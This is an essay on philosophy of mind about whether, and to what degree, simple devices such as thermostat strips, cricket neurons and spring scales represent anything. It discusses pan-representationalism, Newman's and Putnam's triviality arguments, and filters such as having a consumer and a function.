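# Degrees of representation and the worry that everything represents

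## What it means to ask whether, and how much, a state represents

In philosophy and cognitive science, a representation is a state or structure that stands for something else and can be right or wrong about it. Maps, sentences and beliefs are the uncontroversial cases. The controversy is about much simpler things, and a frequent example is the thermostat with a bimetallic strip.

The strip consists of two thin layers of metal, bonded face to face. Because the layers expand by different amounts as they warm, a change in temperature makes the strip curl. One end is fixed to the housing and the other moves freely near an electrical contact. When the room cools far enough, the free end touches the contact, current flows and the furnace starts. When the room warms up, the strip curls away, the circuit breaks and the furnace stops. Turning the dial changes the temperature at which the strip and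 contact meet. This describes the whole mechanism without using the word "representation".

We can also easily describe the same device in representational terms. The bent strip is the *vehicle*, the physical state that does the representing. Its *content* is what it represents, which is the temperature of the room, or perhaps only that the room is too cold. The *consumer* is whatever the vehicle guides in its behaviour, here the circuit and the furnace (for a paper map, it would be the person reading it). *Exploitation* is the consumer's reliance on a relation between vehicle and world to succeed at a task. The furnace keeps the room comfortable only because the strip's curvature varies with the temperature. An identical strip screwed to a fence post would curl just as regularly every night, but there would be no exploitation because nothing would rely on the curling.

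Vehicle and content are easy to confuse. The philosopher Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, distinguishes them using the example of an adding machine. Two physical states of the machine together cause a third. One mapping takes these physical states to numerals, and a second takes the numerals to numbers, so that states standing for 2 and 3 cause a state standing for 5. The physical states do all the causing, and the numbers determine what counts as adding correctly. Egan calls the condition under which a vehicle represents accurately its satisfaction condition. If the strip's content is that the room is below 18 degrees, the strip is accurate in a cold room and inaccurate in a warm room where an iced drink against the housing has cooled it.

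Whether a state represents is also a different question from what it represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* separates them using the example of someone who sees a crumpled newspaper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. We can ask why the inner state is a representation at all (its status), why it is aimed at the newspaper (its target), and why it means *cat* (its content). Whether, and how much, a state represents is a question about its status. But content can't be left out entirely. Many philosophers hold that a state that could never misrepresent does not represent, and as Egan points out, a state must have a definite content before anything can count as getting it wrong.

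### Detectors and maps

A *detector* is a state that responds to one kind of condition and triggers a specific effect. In *Strong Liberal Representationalism*, Artiga adds that detectors tend to be largely innate and gives the example of the field cricket *Gryllus bimaculatus*. Bats hunt this cricket at night by ultrasonic echolocation. The cricket has eardrums on its front legs and 60 to 70 auditory receptors, about a quarter of which respond mainly to high frequencies, including ultrasound. These receptors drive a neuron called AN2, whose firing is necessary and sufficient to make the cricket steer away.

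What relation does AN2 have to bats? Fred Dretske, whose 1988 book *Explaining Behavior* is the usual starting point for theories of this kind, called it indication, and set a severe condition on it. A state R indicates a condition C only if

Pr(C | R) = 1,

that is, only if C is certain given R. Suppose that over one winter the strip closes the contact a thousand times, and that on 999 of these occasions the room is below 18 degrees. On the remaining one, a draught has chilled the strip and nothing else. Taking these frequencies as probabilities, Pr(C | R) is 0.999, and the closed contact does not indicate that the room is below 18 degrees. (It may still indicate that the strip is.) The condition runs in one direction only. A neuron that misses half the bats can indicate bats perfectly well, provided that it never fires without one. Dretske himself later became open to a value somewhat below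 1.

If R guarantees C, then R never occurs without C and so can't misrepresent it. Indication alone therefore isn't representation. Dretske's solution, as Artiga sets it out, is recruitment, in which natural selection or learning connects R to some movement because R has occurred with C often enough. From then on, R represents C. ("Often enough" is already looser than probability 1.) If R later fires when no bat is nearby, that is an error, because R was connected to the movement for having occurred with bats.

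A *structural representation* instead has internal relations that mirror relations in what it represents, and a consumer exploits the mirroring. The mirroring can be imperfect, in which case it is usually called a *homomorphism*, a mapping that preserves relations but may merge distinct items.

Take a village along a single road, with a mill, a church, a school and a station in that order from west to east. A rough sketch of it has three dots in a row, and the middle dot does for both the church and the school. Write h(x) for the dot that stands for place x. The sketch is homomorphic to the village, with respect to east–west order, if for any two places x and y:

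if x is no further east than y, then h(x) is no further right than h(y).

This holds for every pair, including the church and the school, since their shared dot is no further right than itself. But the sketch doesn't show which of the two comes first. Where two dots are distinct, though, their order is reliable. For example, the mill's dot is to the left of the station's, so the mill is west of the station. A sketch with four separate dots in the right order would preserve the full order of the places, and this stricter match is called an isomorphism.

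For the sketch to be a structural representation, someone must also exploit the match. A walker at the mill who sets off east because the station's dot lies to the right is exploiting the order of the dots, while someone who wraps a sandwich in the same sheet of paper is not.

The strip is hard to classify because it looks like a map of temperature when considered by itself, but like a detector when considered with its furnace. Its curvature changes steadily with temperature, so the bend at 18 degrees lies between the bends at 17 and 19, much as the dots lie in the order of the buildings. But an on/off furnace depends on only one point in that series, where the strip meets the contact.

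### The job description challenge

William Ramsey argued in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that a state doesn't count as a representation just because it has the right relation to the world and causes the right behaviour. Under his *job description challenge*, anyone who posits a representation must show what the state does within its system that amounts to functioning as a representation.

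Current flows in the wire between the thermostat and the furnace when the room is cold, about as regularly as the strip bends. The current starts the furnace, and is closer to it in the causal chain than the strip is. The difficulty is that if varying with the temperature and causing the right behaviour were enough for representation, the wire would represent the temperature, and so would the gas valve. Ramsey calls such items "mere causal relays".

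Egan finds at least five conditions in Ramsey's book. The state's function should be sufficiently like that of clear cases, such as public language or maps. Its content should be causally relevant to its role. The theory shouldn't count lots of clearly non-representational things as representations, a result known as *pan-representationalism*. It shouldn't presuppose understanding, or some other capacity that already involves representing. And it shouldn't explain representation away by reducing it to relays. The last two conditions are hard to meet together, because a theory that puts an interpreter of the vehicle into the system assumes what it was supposed to explain, but without any interpreter it is hard to say how the strip differs from the wire.

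For the strip, the challenge is whether "the strip represents the temperature" adds anything to the earlier account of metals, contacts and current. Artiga quotes Ramsey as requiring, at a minimum, that having content be an explanatorily relevant fact about a state. This demand is fair, and most of the dispute about detectors is over whether they can meet it.

### Thermostats, paramecia and paper clips

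The computer scientist John McCarthy did much to make the thermostat a famous example. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) considers a thermostat that turns the heat off a degree above the set temperature and on a degree below it. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, the room is too hot, the room is OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no beliefs to it about the weather, the battle of Waterloo, or even whether the heat is on. On his account, the thermostat can believe that the room is too cold without understanding the concept "too cold", because the internal structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to the language of the people describing the thermostat.

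McCarthy's claim is more careful than its reputation suggests. He separates *legitimate* ascriptions, which express the same information about a machine as they would about a person, from *useful* ones, which help somebody understand, predict or repair it. He grants that ascribing beliefs to simple thermostats is unnecessary and of modest benefit, and he admits to doing it "partly as a provocation". Other things equal, he prefers to ascribe fewer beliefs, so he ascribes none to a stone that doesn't change or behave. He doesn't use complexity as the test, and observes in a note to *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that it is hard to ascribe beliefs to cars even though they are more complex than thermostats.

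This does little to meet Ramsey's challenge, because a description can be convenient for the describer without the strip functioning as a representation. McCarthy would even like to say that a thermostat whose wires have been cut still knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so may help with the repair. That is doubtful on an account that requires a working consumer. His stronger point is that the three beliefs stay more constant across all the thermostats one might build than the mechanisms that measure the temperature do. Ascribing the beliefs therefore captures something that a description of any single mechanism would miss.

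The philosopher Jerry Fodor wanted to draw the line much higher. His 1986 paper "Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations" (paramecia are single-celled organisms) answers a slippery-slope objection to his own theory of mind. As Silvers (1989) reports the objection in *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope*, without a principled way to separate the creatures that can represent from those that can't, there is no good reason to deny that paper clips have representational content.

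According to Silvers, Fodor's answer depends on which properties a creature can respond to selectively. Some properties are *nomic*, meaning that they figure in laws of nature; the intensity of a light is a plausible example. Others, such as Fodor's example of being a crumpled shirt, are not. Roughly, no law connects crumpled shirts, as such, with anything a sense organ does, so a creature that picks them out must be doing something further with what it senses. The thermostat fails this test because temperature is clearly nomic, and a cricket that responds only to ultrasound presumably fails too. Silvers judges the arguments provocative but open to counterexamples, and therefore inconclusive. The test may also be circular, because it may be impossible to establish that a creature is responding to the shirt, rather than to some lawful pattern of light that shirts produce, without first deciding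 whether it represents shirts.

### Four claims that come apart

Neither McCarthy's three beliefs nor Fodor's crumpled shirt involves a scale of representation. Once degrees enter the discussion, it becomes easy to slide between four different claims:

- Detectors and maps differ only in degree.
- Features of representations, such as structural similarity, come in degrees (*graded features*).
- Being a representation comes in degrees (*graded status*).
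- Detectors are full representations.

The bold claim is that detectors are full representations. Artiga calls the view that many detectors are representations *liberal representationalism*. He points out that even philosophers who accept it often treat detectors as a limiting case, representations "in the way zero is a number", as Ruth Millikan put it. His own strong version treats them as full-blown representations, and he defends it on the grounds that attributing content to detectors explains behaviour, guides research and allows for error. He rightly doesn't appeal to degrees, because none of the claims about degrees would establish his view.

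The claim that detectors and maps differ only in degree leaves open which of them represent. A puddle differs from a lake only in degree, yet no puddle is a lake. Similarly, a car's oil-warning light has two states and its fuel gauge has many, and one could build a series of instruments leading smoothly from one to the other (an argument about ever-coarser spring scales relies on such a series). Someone could accept the whole series and still hold that representation begins partway along it. They could also hold that none of the instruments represents, because lights and needles alike are relays until a driver reads them.

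Graded features are even less help. A cloud can resemble the outline of Ireland closely or only vaguely, so its structural similarity to Ireland comes in degrees. But however close the resemblance, the cloud represents nothing, because no consumer relies on its shape to find out anything about Ireland.

Suppose the status of being a representation is graded from 0 to 1, and that the cricket's AN2 neuron scores 0.2 while a walker's memory of a route scores 0.9. (The figures are invented; nobody has such a scale.) Being a representation would then come in degrees, and the detector would fall well short of being a full one. If anything, we need a graded notion of status to say that detectors *barely* represent. Artiga's conclusion could equally be true if representation were all-or-nothing and crickets' neurons counted as representations.

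Judging a particular state therefore takes several steps. The first is to ask whether the state represents at all, that is, whether some consumer relies on a relation between the state and the world, and whether the state could be wrong. The second is to ask how much structure the consumer uses, which makes sense only if there is a consumer. The third is to assess *decoupling*, the degree to which the vehicle can guide behaviour without its target driving it at that moment. The strip shows little decoupling because it bends only with its present temperature, whereas the walker can plan tomorrow's route from the sketch at the kitchen table. The fourth is to ask whether calling the state a representation explains anything that the bare mechanism leaves unexplained, which depends on what the consumer uses and when it can use it. One can then decide whether the answers amount to a yes, a no or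 a place on a scale.

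## Ruling out the criteria that everything satisfies

To represent anything, a state has to stand in some relation to the world, but such relations are very common. If any mapping or correlation is enough, almost everything in the house represents the temperature, not just the thermostat's strip.

The worry about pan-representationalism has three versions. The broadest is that any two things with enough parts correspond under some mapping, so a rock could represent the London Underground. A narrower version is that any two things that vary together correspond. Steel rails lengthen in the heat, so their length would represent the weather. The narrowest is that every detector represents, provided that someone designed it or natural selection produced it. This would include smoke alarms and the cricket's AN2 neuron but exclude rocks and rails. There are good arguments against the broadest version,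 and it is easy to mistake them for arguments against the narrowest.

### Newman's argument

The argument behind the largest worry was originally about physics. Bertrand Russell had claimed that we know only the structure of the unperceived world. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that this would amount to knowing almost nothing about it.

Newman uses "the same structure" to mean an isomorphism, the strict match in the four-dot village sketch. The members of one collection pair off one to one with the members of another, and two members are related exactly when their partners are. His example is a group of people drawn as dots, with a line between two dots whenever the people they stand for are acquainted. Being joined by a line needn't otherwise resemble being acquainted.

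Suppose a drawing represents ten acquaintances as dots, some of them joined. We can take any ten objects, such as the contents of a kitchen drawer, and pair each dot with a different object however we like. We can then call two objects "linked" if their dots are joined. On Russell's definition, a relation is just the set of pairs it holds between, so being linked is a relation, and the objects in the drawer have the same structure as the acquaintances. Since this works for any ten objects, to claim that *some* relation gives a collection a certain structure is to claim only that the collection has the right number of members.

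One might object that "linked" isn't a real relation, because it only lists pairs. Newman considered excluding such "fictitious" relations and answered that real but trivial ones are just as easy to find. Suppose we want a relation that holds between one event, *a*, and each of three others, α, β and γ, and between no other pairs. The relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" fits, and it isn't a mere list. We can't keep only the important relations unless we can compare their importance, and Newman saw no way to do that when all we know about them is which things they hold between. He concluded that a statement about structure is informative only if it concerns "a given, definite, relation".

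The thermostat shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that the strip can take ten positions, from nearly straight to tightly curled, and that we care about ten temperatures, from 11 to 20 degrees. The number of one-to-one pairings is

10! = 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800.

However scrambled a pairing of positions with temperatures is, we can invent a relation that it preserves. Call one temperature "zotter than" another if it is paired with the more curled position. If "more curled than" may match "zotter than", with the relation defined afresh for each pairing, all 3,628,800 pairings preserve structure. But if we insist from the start that "more curled than" must match "hotter than", only one pairing does, because the straightest position has to go with 11 degrees, the next straightest with 12, and so on.

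*Structure, Knowledge, and Ostension* argues that Newman's problem loses its force once we allow people to refer to a relation without having an identifying description of it. One of its examples is the orientation of a map, which people establish by how they use the map rather than by any single act of pointing. This seems right, and it is a useful hint for cases like the cricket, where nobody describes or points at anything, so use alone would have to fix the relation.

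### Rocks and walls that compute

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar argument against computation. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a finite number of states and rules for moving between them. Putnam claimed that every ordinary physical object implements every such automaton. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) reconstructs the proof for a rock between 12:00 and 12:07.

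The rock never returns to exactly the same total physical state, because radiation from outside keeps changing it. We can therefore label the states it passes through in the seven minutes s₁ to s₇, without any overlap. Now choose an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, and define

a = s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇
b = s₂ or s₄ or s₆.

If a counts as A and b counts as B, the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the automaton requires. For a different automaton, we only need to group the minutes differently.

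Chalmers objects that this matches only one run of the automaton. In a real implementation, state a would lead to state b however the system got into a, whereas a knock at 12:03 could have sent the rock into some other state. The automaton may also have rules for states that it didn't reach in those seven minutes, and nothing in the rock corresponds to them.

Chalmers then shows that both faults are easy to repair. Suppose that the object contains a clock, meaning any part that reliably runs through a sequence of states, and a dial, any part that stays in whatever position it is put in. With the dial at 1, the clock's successive readings map to the states in the automaton's actual run. If the run missed some state, the clock's first reading with the dial at 2 maps to that state, and the later readings map to the states that follow it. Further dial positions cover any states that remain. Every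 rule now holds reliably, including the rules for states the actual run never reaches. So demanding reliability doesn't rule out trivial implementations of automata that take no input, and Chalmers turns to a different class of automata, for which implementation is a much stronger constraint.

In his 1990 address *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (2002) applies the same idea to the wall behind him. Some pattern of molecular movement in the wall is isomorphic to the structure of WordStar, an early word processor, so by the standard definition the wall is running WordStar. Searle thinks a tighter definition could probably exclude the wall. His deeper complaint is that something is a computer only relative to someone who treats its physical states as 0s and 1s. He contrasts computers with thermostats, which count as thermostats because of their physical effects.

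Putnam and Searle both exploit the simple mapping account of computation. *Computation in Context* (2024) states it as the view that a system implements a computation if some mapping makes the system's changes of state mirror the formal ones. Few people defend the account in this bare form. *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* lists twelve authors who have responded to the critique, and says that they generally accept that an unrestricted mapping would be fatal and so constrain the mapping.

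One possible constraint is to allow only natural states, since "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" is a strange thing to count as a single state, just as "denoted by letters of different alphabets" is a strange relation. But Chalmers doubts that there is an objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could serve this purpose, much as Newman doubted that there was one between important and trivial relations. It is more promising to ask whether the system or its interpreter does the computation. To group the rock's minutes correctly, we must already have worked out what the automaton will do, so the rock contributes nothing. The forum post *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* similarly attributes the failure of these arguments to computational complexity. A flexible mapping fitted to an artificial neural network raises the same suspicion, that the computation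 is done in the mapping rather than in the network.

### Why simple devices suffer most

Fixing the relation in advance cut 3,628,800 pairings to one, but it narrows the options far less for a cruder device. A contact with two states, open and closed, can be matched to the same ten temperatures in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, since each temperature can go with either state. Two of these assignments use only one state, and excluding them leaves 1,022. If "closed" has to go with the colder temperatures, only the boundary between the states can vary, and it can fall in any of the nine gaps between the ten temperatures. That leaves nine assignments, or about one in 114.

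The same calculation for devices with more states shows how quickly the test becomes harder to pass by luck:

| States of the device | Assignments of ten temperatures that use every state | Assignments that keep the order | Share that keep the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,022 | 9 | 1 in 114 |
| 3 | 55,980 | 36 | 1 in 1,555 |
| 5 | 5,103,000 | 126 | 1 in 40,500 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 1 | 1 in 3,628,800 |

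Real devices don't draw their assignments at random, so these shares aren't literally probabilities. Still, if nothing connected the positions to the temperatures, an ordered match between ten positions and ten temperatures would be very surprising, while an ordered match between two positions and ten temperatures would be only mildly so. With many two-state things to choose from, we would expect several to fit.

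Coarse maps have the same problem. A detailed street map of Madison, Wisconsin, fits Madison and probably nowhere else. With all but a few landmarks removed, it may also fit the city of Waterbury. With a few more removed, it may fit an office floor plan or an amusement park. The relation isn't contrived, since "farther apart on the paper" matches "farther apart on the ground" in every case, but it holds in too many places. A visitor who took the map to Waterbury by mistake might even find her hotel, but only by luck. It is a map of Madison because someone drew it for Madison and people use it to get around there.

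### Four filters

Fixing the relation in advance is one filter, and we need three more: a consumer, a function, and success that depends on the relation.

**Fixing the relation in advance** rules out the rock that represents the Underground and the wall that runs WordStar, but it doesn't rule out things that really do vary together. The rock expands slightly as it warms, so its length preserves the order of air temperatures. A rail's length does too, so the rock's length also preserves the order of the rail's lengths. Ten quantities that all rise with the temperature correspond to one another in 10 × 9 = 90 ways, counting both directions because similarity is symmetric. Egan points out that representation isn't symmetric, since the strip may represent the room's temperature without the temperature representing the strip.

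Appealing to causation instead of similarity only partly helps. Causation at least has a direction, since thoughts about cats don't usually cause cats. But Egan notes that if an inner state means *cat* because cats cause it, it would also seem to mean everything else in the causal chain, including the cat-like pattern on the retina.

Requiring **a consumer** rules out the rock and the rail as representations of temperature, because nothing adjusts its behaviour to their length. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) illustrates the difference this makes with the Survey of India. Under some mapping, the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade, a parade ground in London, already corresponded to the settlements, mountains and rivers of India. The British still carried out the survey because it produced sheets of paper on which the distance between marks, which readers can easily see, matched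 distance on the ground, which mattered to the colonial government.

Shea therefore defines a structural correspondence as *exploitable* by a system if the system's processing is systematically sensitive to the relation among the vehicles, and if the relation among things in the world is significant for the system. This definition avoids the problem with "natural" and "important", because the restrictions come from the system itself. It also avoids an obvious circularity, since neither condition mentions exploitation.

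Requiring a **function** rules out accidental arrangements. Suppose a log wedged in a mountain stream floats up each spring when the snow melts, letting water spill into a meadow. The log's height varies with the melt, and the spill varies with the log's height. But no time counts as too early for the meadow to flood, so the log's position can't be an error. If a farmer builds the same arrangement to water the meadow in spring, a branch that jams it open in January does produce an error. Functions can also come from natural selection or learning. Shea looks for outcomes that a system produces robustly, from a variety of starting points, and that a process such as design, selection or learning has stabilised. It is a little uncomfortable that one of two identical logs can have a function the other lacks because of their histories, but without some standard of success, nothing would count as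 a mistake.

**Success that depends on the relation** removes correspondences that contribute nothing to a system's success. The strip's electrical resistance rises with the temperature, in the same order as its curvature. But if someone glues the strip's free end in place, the furnace will stay on or off whatever the temperature, and the room will end up too hot or too cold, even though the resistance still tracks the temperature perfectly. The thermostat's success therefore depends on the curvature and not on the resistance. The filter can also settle what a vehicle represents. If the curvature also matched air pressure, that match wouldn't help keep the room comfortable, so the filter would remove it.

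Here is how the filters treat five test cases, together with the wire that runs from the thermostat to the furnace:

| Vehicle and supposed content | Relation fixed in advance | Consumer | Function | Success depends on the relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock's length, air temperature | Yes | No | No | No |
| Tree's rings, its age | Yes | Outside reader only | No | For the reader |
| Height in a fractionation column, boiling point | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
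| Wall thermometer's mercury, temperature | Yes | Outside reader only | Yes | For the reader |
| Thermostat's strip, room temperature | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Current in the wire, cold room | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Tree rings carry information, and people can treat them almost like a language. Rabern (2017), in *Tree-ring semantics*, gives them a formal syntax, with symbols for pith, rings and bark, and sets out to give them a compositional semantics, in which the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of its parts. Nothing in the tree counts the rings, but a forester can, so they meet the demand for a consumer if we allow outside readers. They still lack the required function, because neither a designer nor natural selection produced them to record the tree's age. A museum gives them that function when it mounts a slice of trunk and labels the rings with dates.

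The fractionation column, the tall tower in which refineries separate crude oil, is harder to exclude. Hot vapour cools as it rises, and each component condenses at the height where the temperature has dropped to about its boiling point. Petrol comes off near the top and heavy oils near the bottom, so height preserves the order of boiling points, in reverse. Engineers designed the tower to do this, and the refinery would fail if the order broke down. Only the requirement of a consumer excludes the column. The outlet pipes are fixed in place and carry off whatever condenses beside them. The refinery relies on getting petrol from the top pipe, but as a product and not as a guide to something else. That distinction is reasonable, though not perfectly sharp. A sensor on the tower that adjusted a valve would have a consumer, but then the representation would be the sensor's state and not the column's.

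### The thermometer and the thermostat

Lee, Myers and Rabin describe the thermometer using an *interpretation function* that maps vehicles to contents, such as 6 cm of mercury to 30 °C. Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, treats liquid thermometers as typical analog representations and holds that structural representations are just analog representations. So a wall thermometer is a structural representation, but it needs someone to read it. In an empty house, the mercury rises and falls and nothing happens as a result. If the factory prints the scale five degrees too high, every reading is wrong, but the mercury behaves exactly as it would have otherwise.

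The thermostat's consumer is inside the system, so the strip still controls the furnace when the owners are on holiday, and the pipes can still freeze if the strip jams. The thermostat does get its purpose from people, since engineers built it to control temperature and a householder set the dial to 18 degrees. The cricket's AN2 neuron doesn't depend on people even for its purpose, because natural selection connected it to steering.

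The thermometer's dependence on a reader doesn't affect whether it represents, since paper maps need readers too and are among the clearest representations we have. But that dependence matters a great deal for theories of mind. As Shea explains, words plausibly get their meaning from the thoughts of the people who use them, but thoughts can't all get their meaning from further thoughts without a regress. At least some brain states must therefore be more like the strip than the mercury, with a consumer in the same system, and they must also have a purpose that no outsider gave them.

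The same contrast limits Searle's complaint. Whether a wall is running WordStar may well depend on the observer, but the strip switches the furnace no matter who is looking. Searle could still reply that we decide what counts as the right temperature. He would be correct about thermostats, but the reply doesn't extend to crickets, because a cricket that steers the wrong way gets eaten regardless of what any observer thinks.

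Fixing the relation in advance answers the largest worry, and also requiring a consumer and a function answers the worry about mere correlation. The worry about detectors remains after all four filters. The thermostat's strip passes them, and so does the Watt governor, whose spinning arms rise as a steam engine speeds up and throttle its steam. The wire, Ramsey's mere causal relay, passes too, because an electrician installed it to start the furnace and the room stays comfortable only while its current correlates with the room being cold. The filters therefore separate the strip from rocks, rails and tree rings, but not from the wire. They also leave open whether calling either the strip or the wire a representation explains anything. Anyone who accepts that the strip represents but finds it absurd to say the same of the wire needs another condition that the strip meets and the wire doesn't.

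## Measuring how much structure the system uses

The thermostat's strip can take a range of shapes, whereas the wire to the furnace either carries current or doesn't. Perhaps the strip represents the temperature and the wire doesn't because the strip has more structure. To find out, we need a way to measure structure and how much of it the thermostat uses.

A car's oil light has far fewer states than its fuel gauge, but a driver can rely on either. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, concludes that the light is "just a less discriminating measuring instrument". On this view, having fewer states limits how much something can express but doesn't stop it from representing.

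The comparison rests on a more general argument that detectors are structural representations. Many things called detectors have graded states. The activity of some fruit fly neurons, for example, varies with temperature, much as the strip's curvature does, so the activity levels preserve the order of the temperatures. A detector with only two states preserves some of this order, though less. Morgan also compares Dretske's account of detectors with the psychologist Randy Gallistel's account of structural representation. Gallistel requires a homomorphism between vehicle and target, causal relations that maintain it, and a use for the vehicle in guiding behaviour towards the target. Dretske's recruited indicators depend on the target and guide behaviour. If reliable dependence always brings some homomorphism, anything that satisfies one account satisfies the other.

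Circadian clocks, the biochemical cycles of roughly 24 hours that daylight keeps in step with the sun, satisfy both accounts. The Somalian cavefish has lived without sunlight for millions of years, and its "clock" has a period of 47 hours. This clock still helps regulate the fish's metabolism, but it doesn't respond to day and night. Morgan points out that it satisfies neither account.

### Ever-coarser springs

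Another argument for the same conclusion moves in smaller steps, using an imaginary series of spring scales. The first spring lengthens by a centimetre for each gram we hang on it and doesn't move in between. It is less precise than an ordinary spring, but it still measures weight, just as a digital watch still measures time. The next spring moves only every 2 grams, so 2 grams and 3 grams stretch it equally. Later springs move every 4 grams, every 8 grams, and so on, until one moves only at 100 kilograms. That last spring is really a switch. It meets Dretske's condition for indication, because if it has stretched, the probability that the load is at least 100 kilograms is 1. No step in the series seems to turn a measuring instrument into something else, so on this argument detectors are a limiting case of structural representation.

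The series gives us something to measure, though whether small steps can erase a difference in kind is a further question. Suppose the load is always a whole number of grams from 0 to 15, and all sixteen weights are equally likely. A spring that moves every *k* grams then has 16/*k* states, each covering *k* of the weights.

We could measure the spring's richness by the information that its length carries about the load. Each bit halves the number of possibilities, so the spring carries

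log₂(16/*k*) bits.

Or we could count the pairs of weights that the spring puts in order, by being longer for the heavier one. Sixteen weights make 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs. The spring fails to order two weights only if they share a state. Each state contains *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, and there are 16/*k* states, so the number of ordered pairs is

120 − 8(*k* − 1).

| Spring moves every | States | Bits | Pairs ordered |
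|---|---|---|---|
| 1 g | 16 | 4 (100%) | 120 (100%) |
| 2 g | 8 | 3 (75%) | 112 (93%) |
| 4 g | 4 | 2 (50%) | 96 (80%) |
| 8 g | 2 | 1 (25%) | 64 (53%) |
| 16 g | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Within this range of weights, the 8-gram spring acts as a switch. It carries a quarter as much information as the finest spring, but it orders more than half of the pairs of weights.

The two measures can rank the same two springs differently. An uneven spring might stay still for any load up to 8 grams and then move at every gram from 9 to 15. It carries about 2.2 bits, slightly more than the 4-gram spring. But it can't order any of the 36 pairs among the nine lightest loads, so it orders only 84 pairs, against the 4-gram spring's 96. Calling one spring "richer" than another therefore means little until we say what we are measuring, and that should depend on the task. Bits matter more for identifying the load, and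 ordered pairs matter more for telling which of two bags is heavier.

The 16-gram spring never moves in this range, so it behaves like a steel bar. It still satisfies the definition of a homomorphism from the village sketch, because a heavier load never makes it shorter. If preserving order in this weak sense were enough to justify each step from one spring to the next, it would also justify the step to the bar. We stop at the switch because no consumer can rely on a length that never changes, so the argument depends on use as well as resemblance.

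### Granularity and relations

The springs differ in *granularity*, the number of distinct states a vehicle can take within a given range of its target. Maps can also differ in how many relations among their parts a reader can use.

Two maps show the same five cities, A to E, in the same positions, with darker dots for larger cities. One map has two shades and the other has three. On both maps, D is darker than E, so D is the larger city. Only the three-shade map shows that A and B are larger than D. The distances and directions are the same on both maps, so the three-shade map has finer granularity but no more spatial relations.

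We can also reduce the number of relations while keeping the granularity the same. The village sketch with four dots has six pairs of places, and a walker can use it to get from either place in a pair to the other. Three dots give three pairs, two give one, and a single dot gives none. We could print that single dot in any of fifty shades to show the size of the mill, but a walker couldn't use it to find the station (ignoring the edges of the paper).

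A spring scale is like the single dot because it has only one length at a time. "Longer than" relates lengths the spring could have, not parts of the spring that each stand for a weight. A map's dots are all on the paper together, so a reader can measure the distance from one to another. The series of springs therefore connects the fuel gauge to the oil light, but it doesn't connect either to a map. Defenders of the argument could build another series by removing dots from a map one at a time, but they would need to argue for it separately.

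A system can use many parts of a representational vehicle without a human reading it. Morgan discusses Ramsey's example of a toy car with an S-shaped groove inside it. As the car moves forward, a rudder follows the groove and turns the wheels, which keeps the car on an S-shaped road. Each stretch of the groove guides the car along a different stretch of the road. If we straightened one bend in the groove, the car would leave the road at the corresponding bend.

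Maley would object to such a sharp line between gauges and maps. On his account, a vehicle is an analog representation if some physical magnitude of it varies monotonically with the target, which means that the magnitude never falls as the target rises. He allows for coarseness by including a resolution, *r*. The springs have resolutions of 1, 2, 4 and 8 grams. Every increase of at least *r* shows up on a stepped spring, and some smaller increases do too. The 4-gram spring responds to a change from 3 to 4 grams but not to a change from 4 to 7, so Maley isn't quite right that an increase shows up only if it is larger than *r*. He then extends the account to several dimensions so that it covers photographs, maps and three-dimensional models, and for this reason he equates structural with analog representation.

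In *Structural and Analog Representation*, Maley grants that this may seem implausible, because typical maps are much more complex than thermometers. The extension does show what maps and thermometers have in common, and the notion of resolution gives "coarse" a precise meaning. But the number of dimensions still affects what a consumer can do with a representation. Shea, for instance, counts maps as structural representations but not liquid thermometers. He requires a relation between vehicles to represent a relation between things in the world, and someone who reads 20 degrees off a thermometer needn't be using any such relation. Maley also deliberately leaves aside what makes something a representation, so his account can't settle whether the oil light is one. Even within analog representation, a single scale may not be enough, since Lee and colleagues propose three independent measures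 of how analog a system is.

Granularity and the number of relations don't measure accuracy. Suppose you predict that a friend will order green jasmine tea, while someone else predicts only that she will order tea. She orders black tea with vanilla. Your prediction was more detailed, but the other one was right. Similarly, if the 1-gram spring has a 3-gram hook that nobody has allowed for, every reading is 3 grams too high, even though the spring still carries 4 bits and orders all 120 pairs.

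More detail isn't always useful. When a driver is parking, a warning tone that rises as the gap closes is more helpful than a single alarm. At motorway speed, the single alarm is probably better, because the extra distinctions would confuse the driver. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, also hold that greater similarity between a representational vehicle and its target improves performance only up to a point. Very detailed models take more time and resources to run, and a model that fits past data too closely tends to predict badly.

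### Structure in the vehicle and structure in use

A map's contour lines show the shape of hills, but a hiker who can't read them can't use that structure. The strip in a thermostat also has structure that its consumer may not use.

Suppose the ten temperatures from 11 to 20 degrees are equally likely and the strip has a distinct bend for each. An on/off furnace set to 18 degrees burns whenever the room is colder than that. It treats the seven temperatures from 11 to 17 alike, and also the three from 18 to 20, so it distinguishes only 7 × 3 = 21 of the 45 pairs. A furnace with a *proportional controller* burns harder the further the room is below the setting. If it adds a fifth of full power for each degree, it runs at 20 per cent at 17 degrees, 40 per cent at 16, and so on, up to full power at 13 degrees and below. It still treats 11, 12 and 13 alike, and also 18, 19 and 20, but it distinguishes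 the other 39 pairs.

| | Distinct states or responses | Bits | Pairs distinguished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strip | 10 | 3.32 | 45 |
| Proportional controller | 6 | 2.37 | 39 |
| On/off furnace | 2 | 0.88 | 21 |

The two thermostats may have identical strips, whose bend varies continuously. At a fixed setting, the on/off furnace responds only to whether the bend passes a single threshold, while the proportional controller uses several thresholds.

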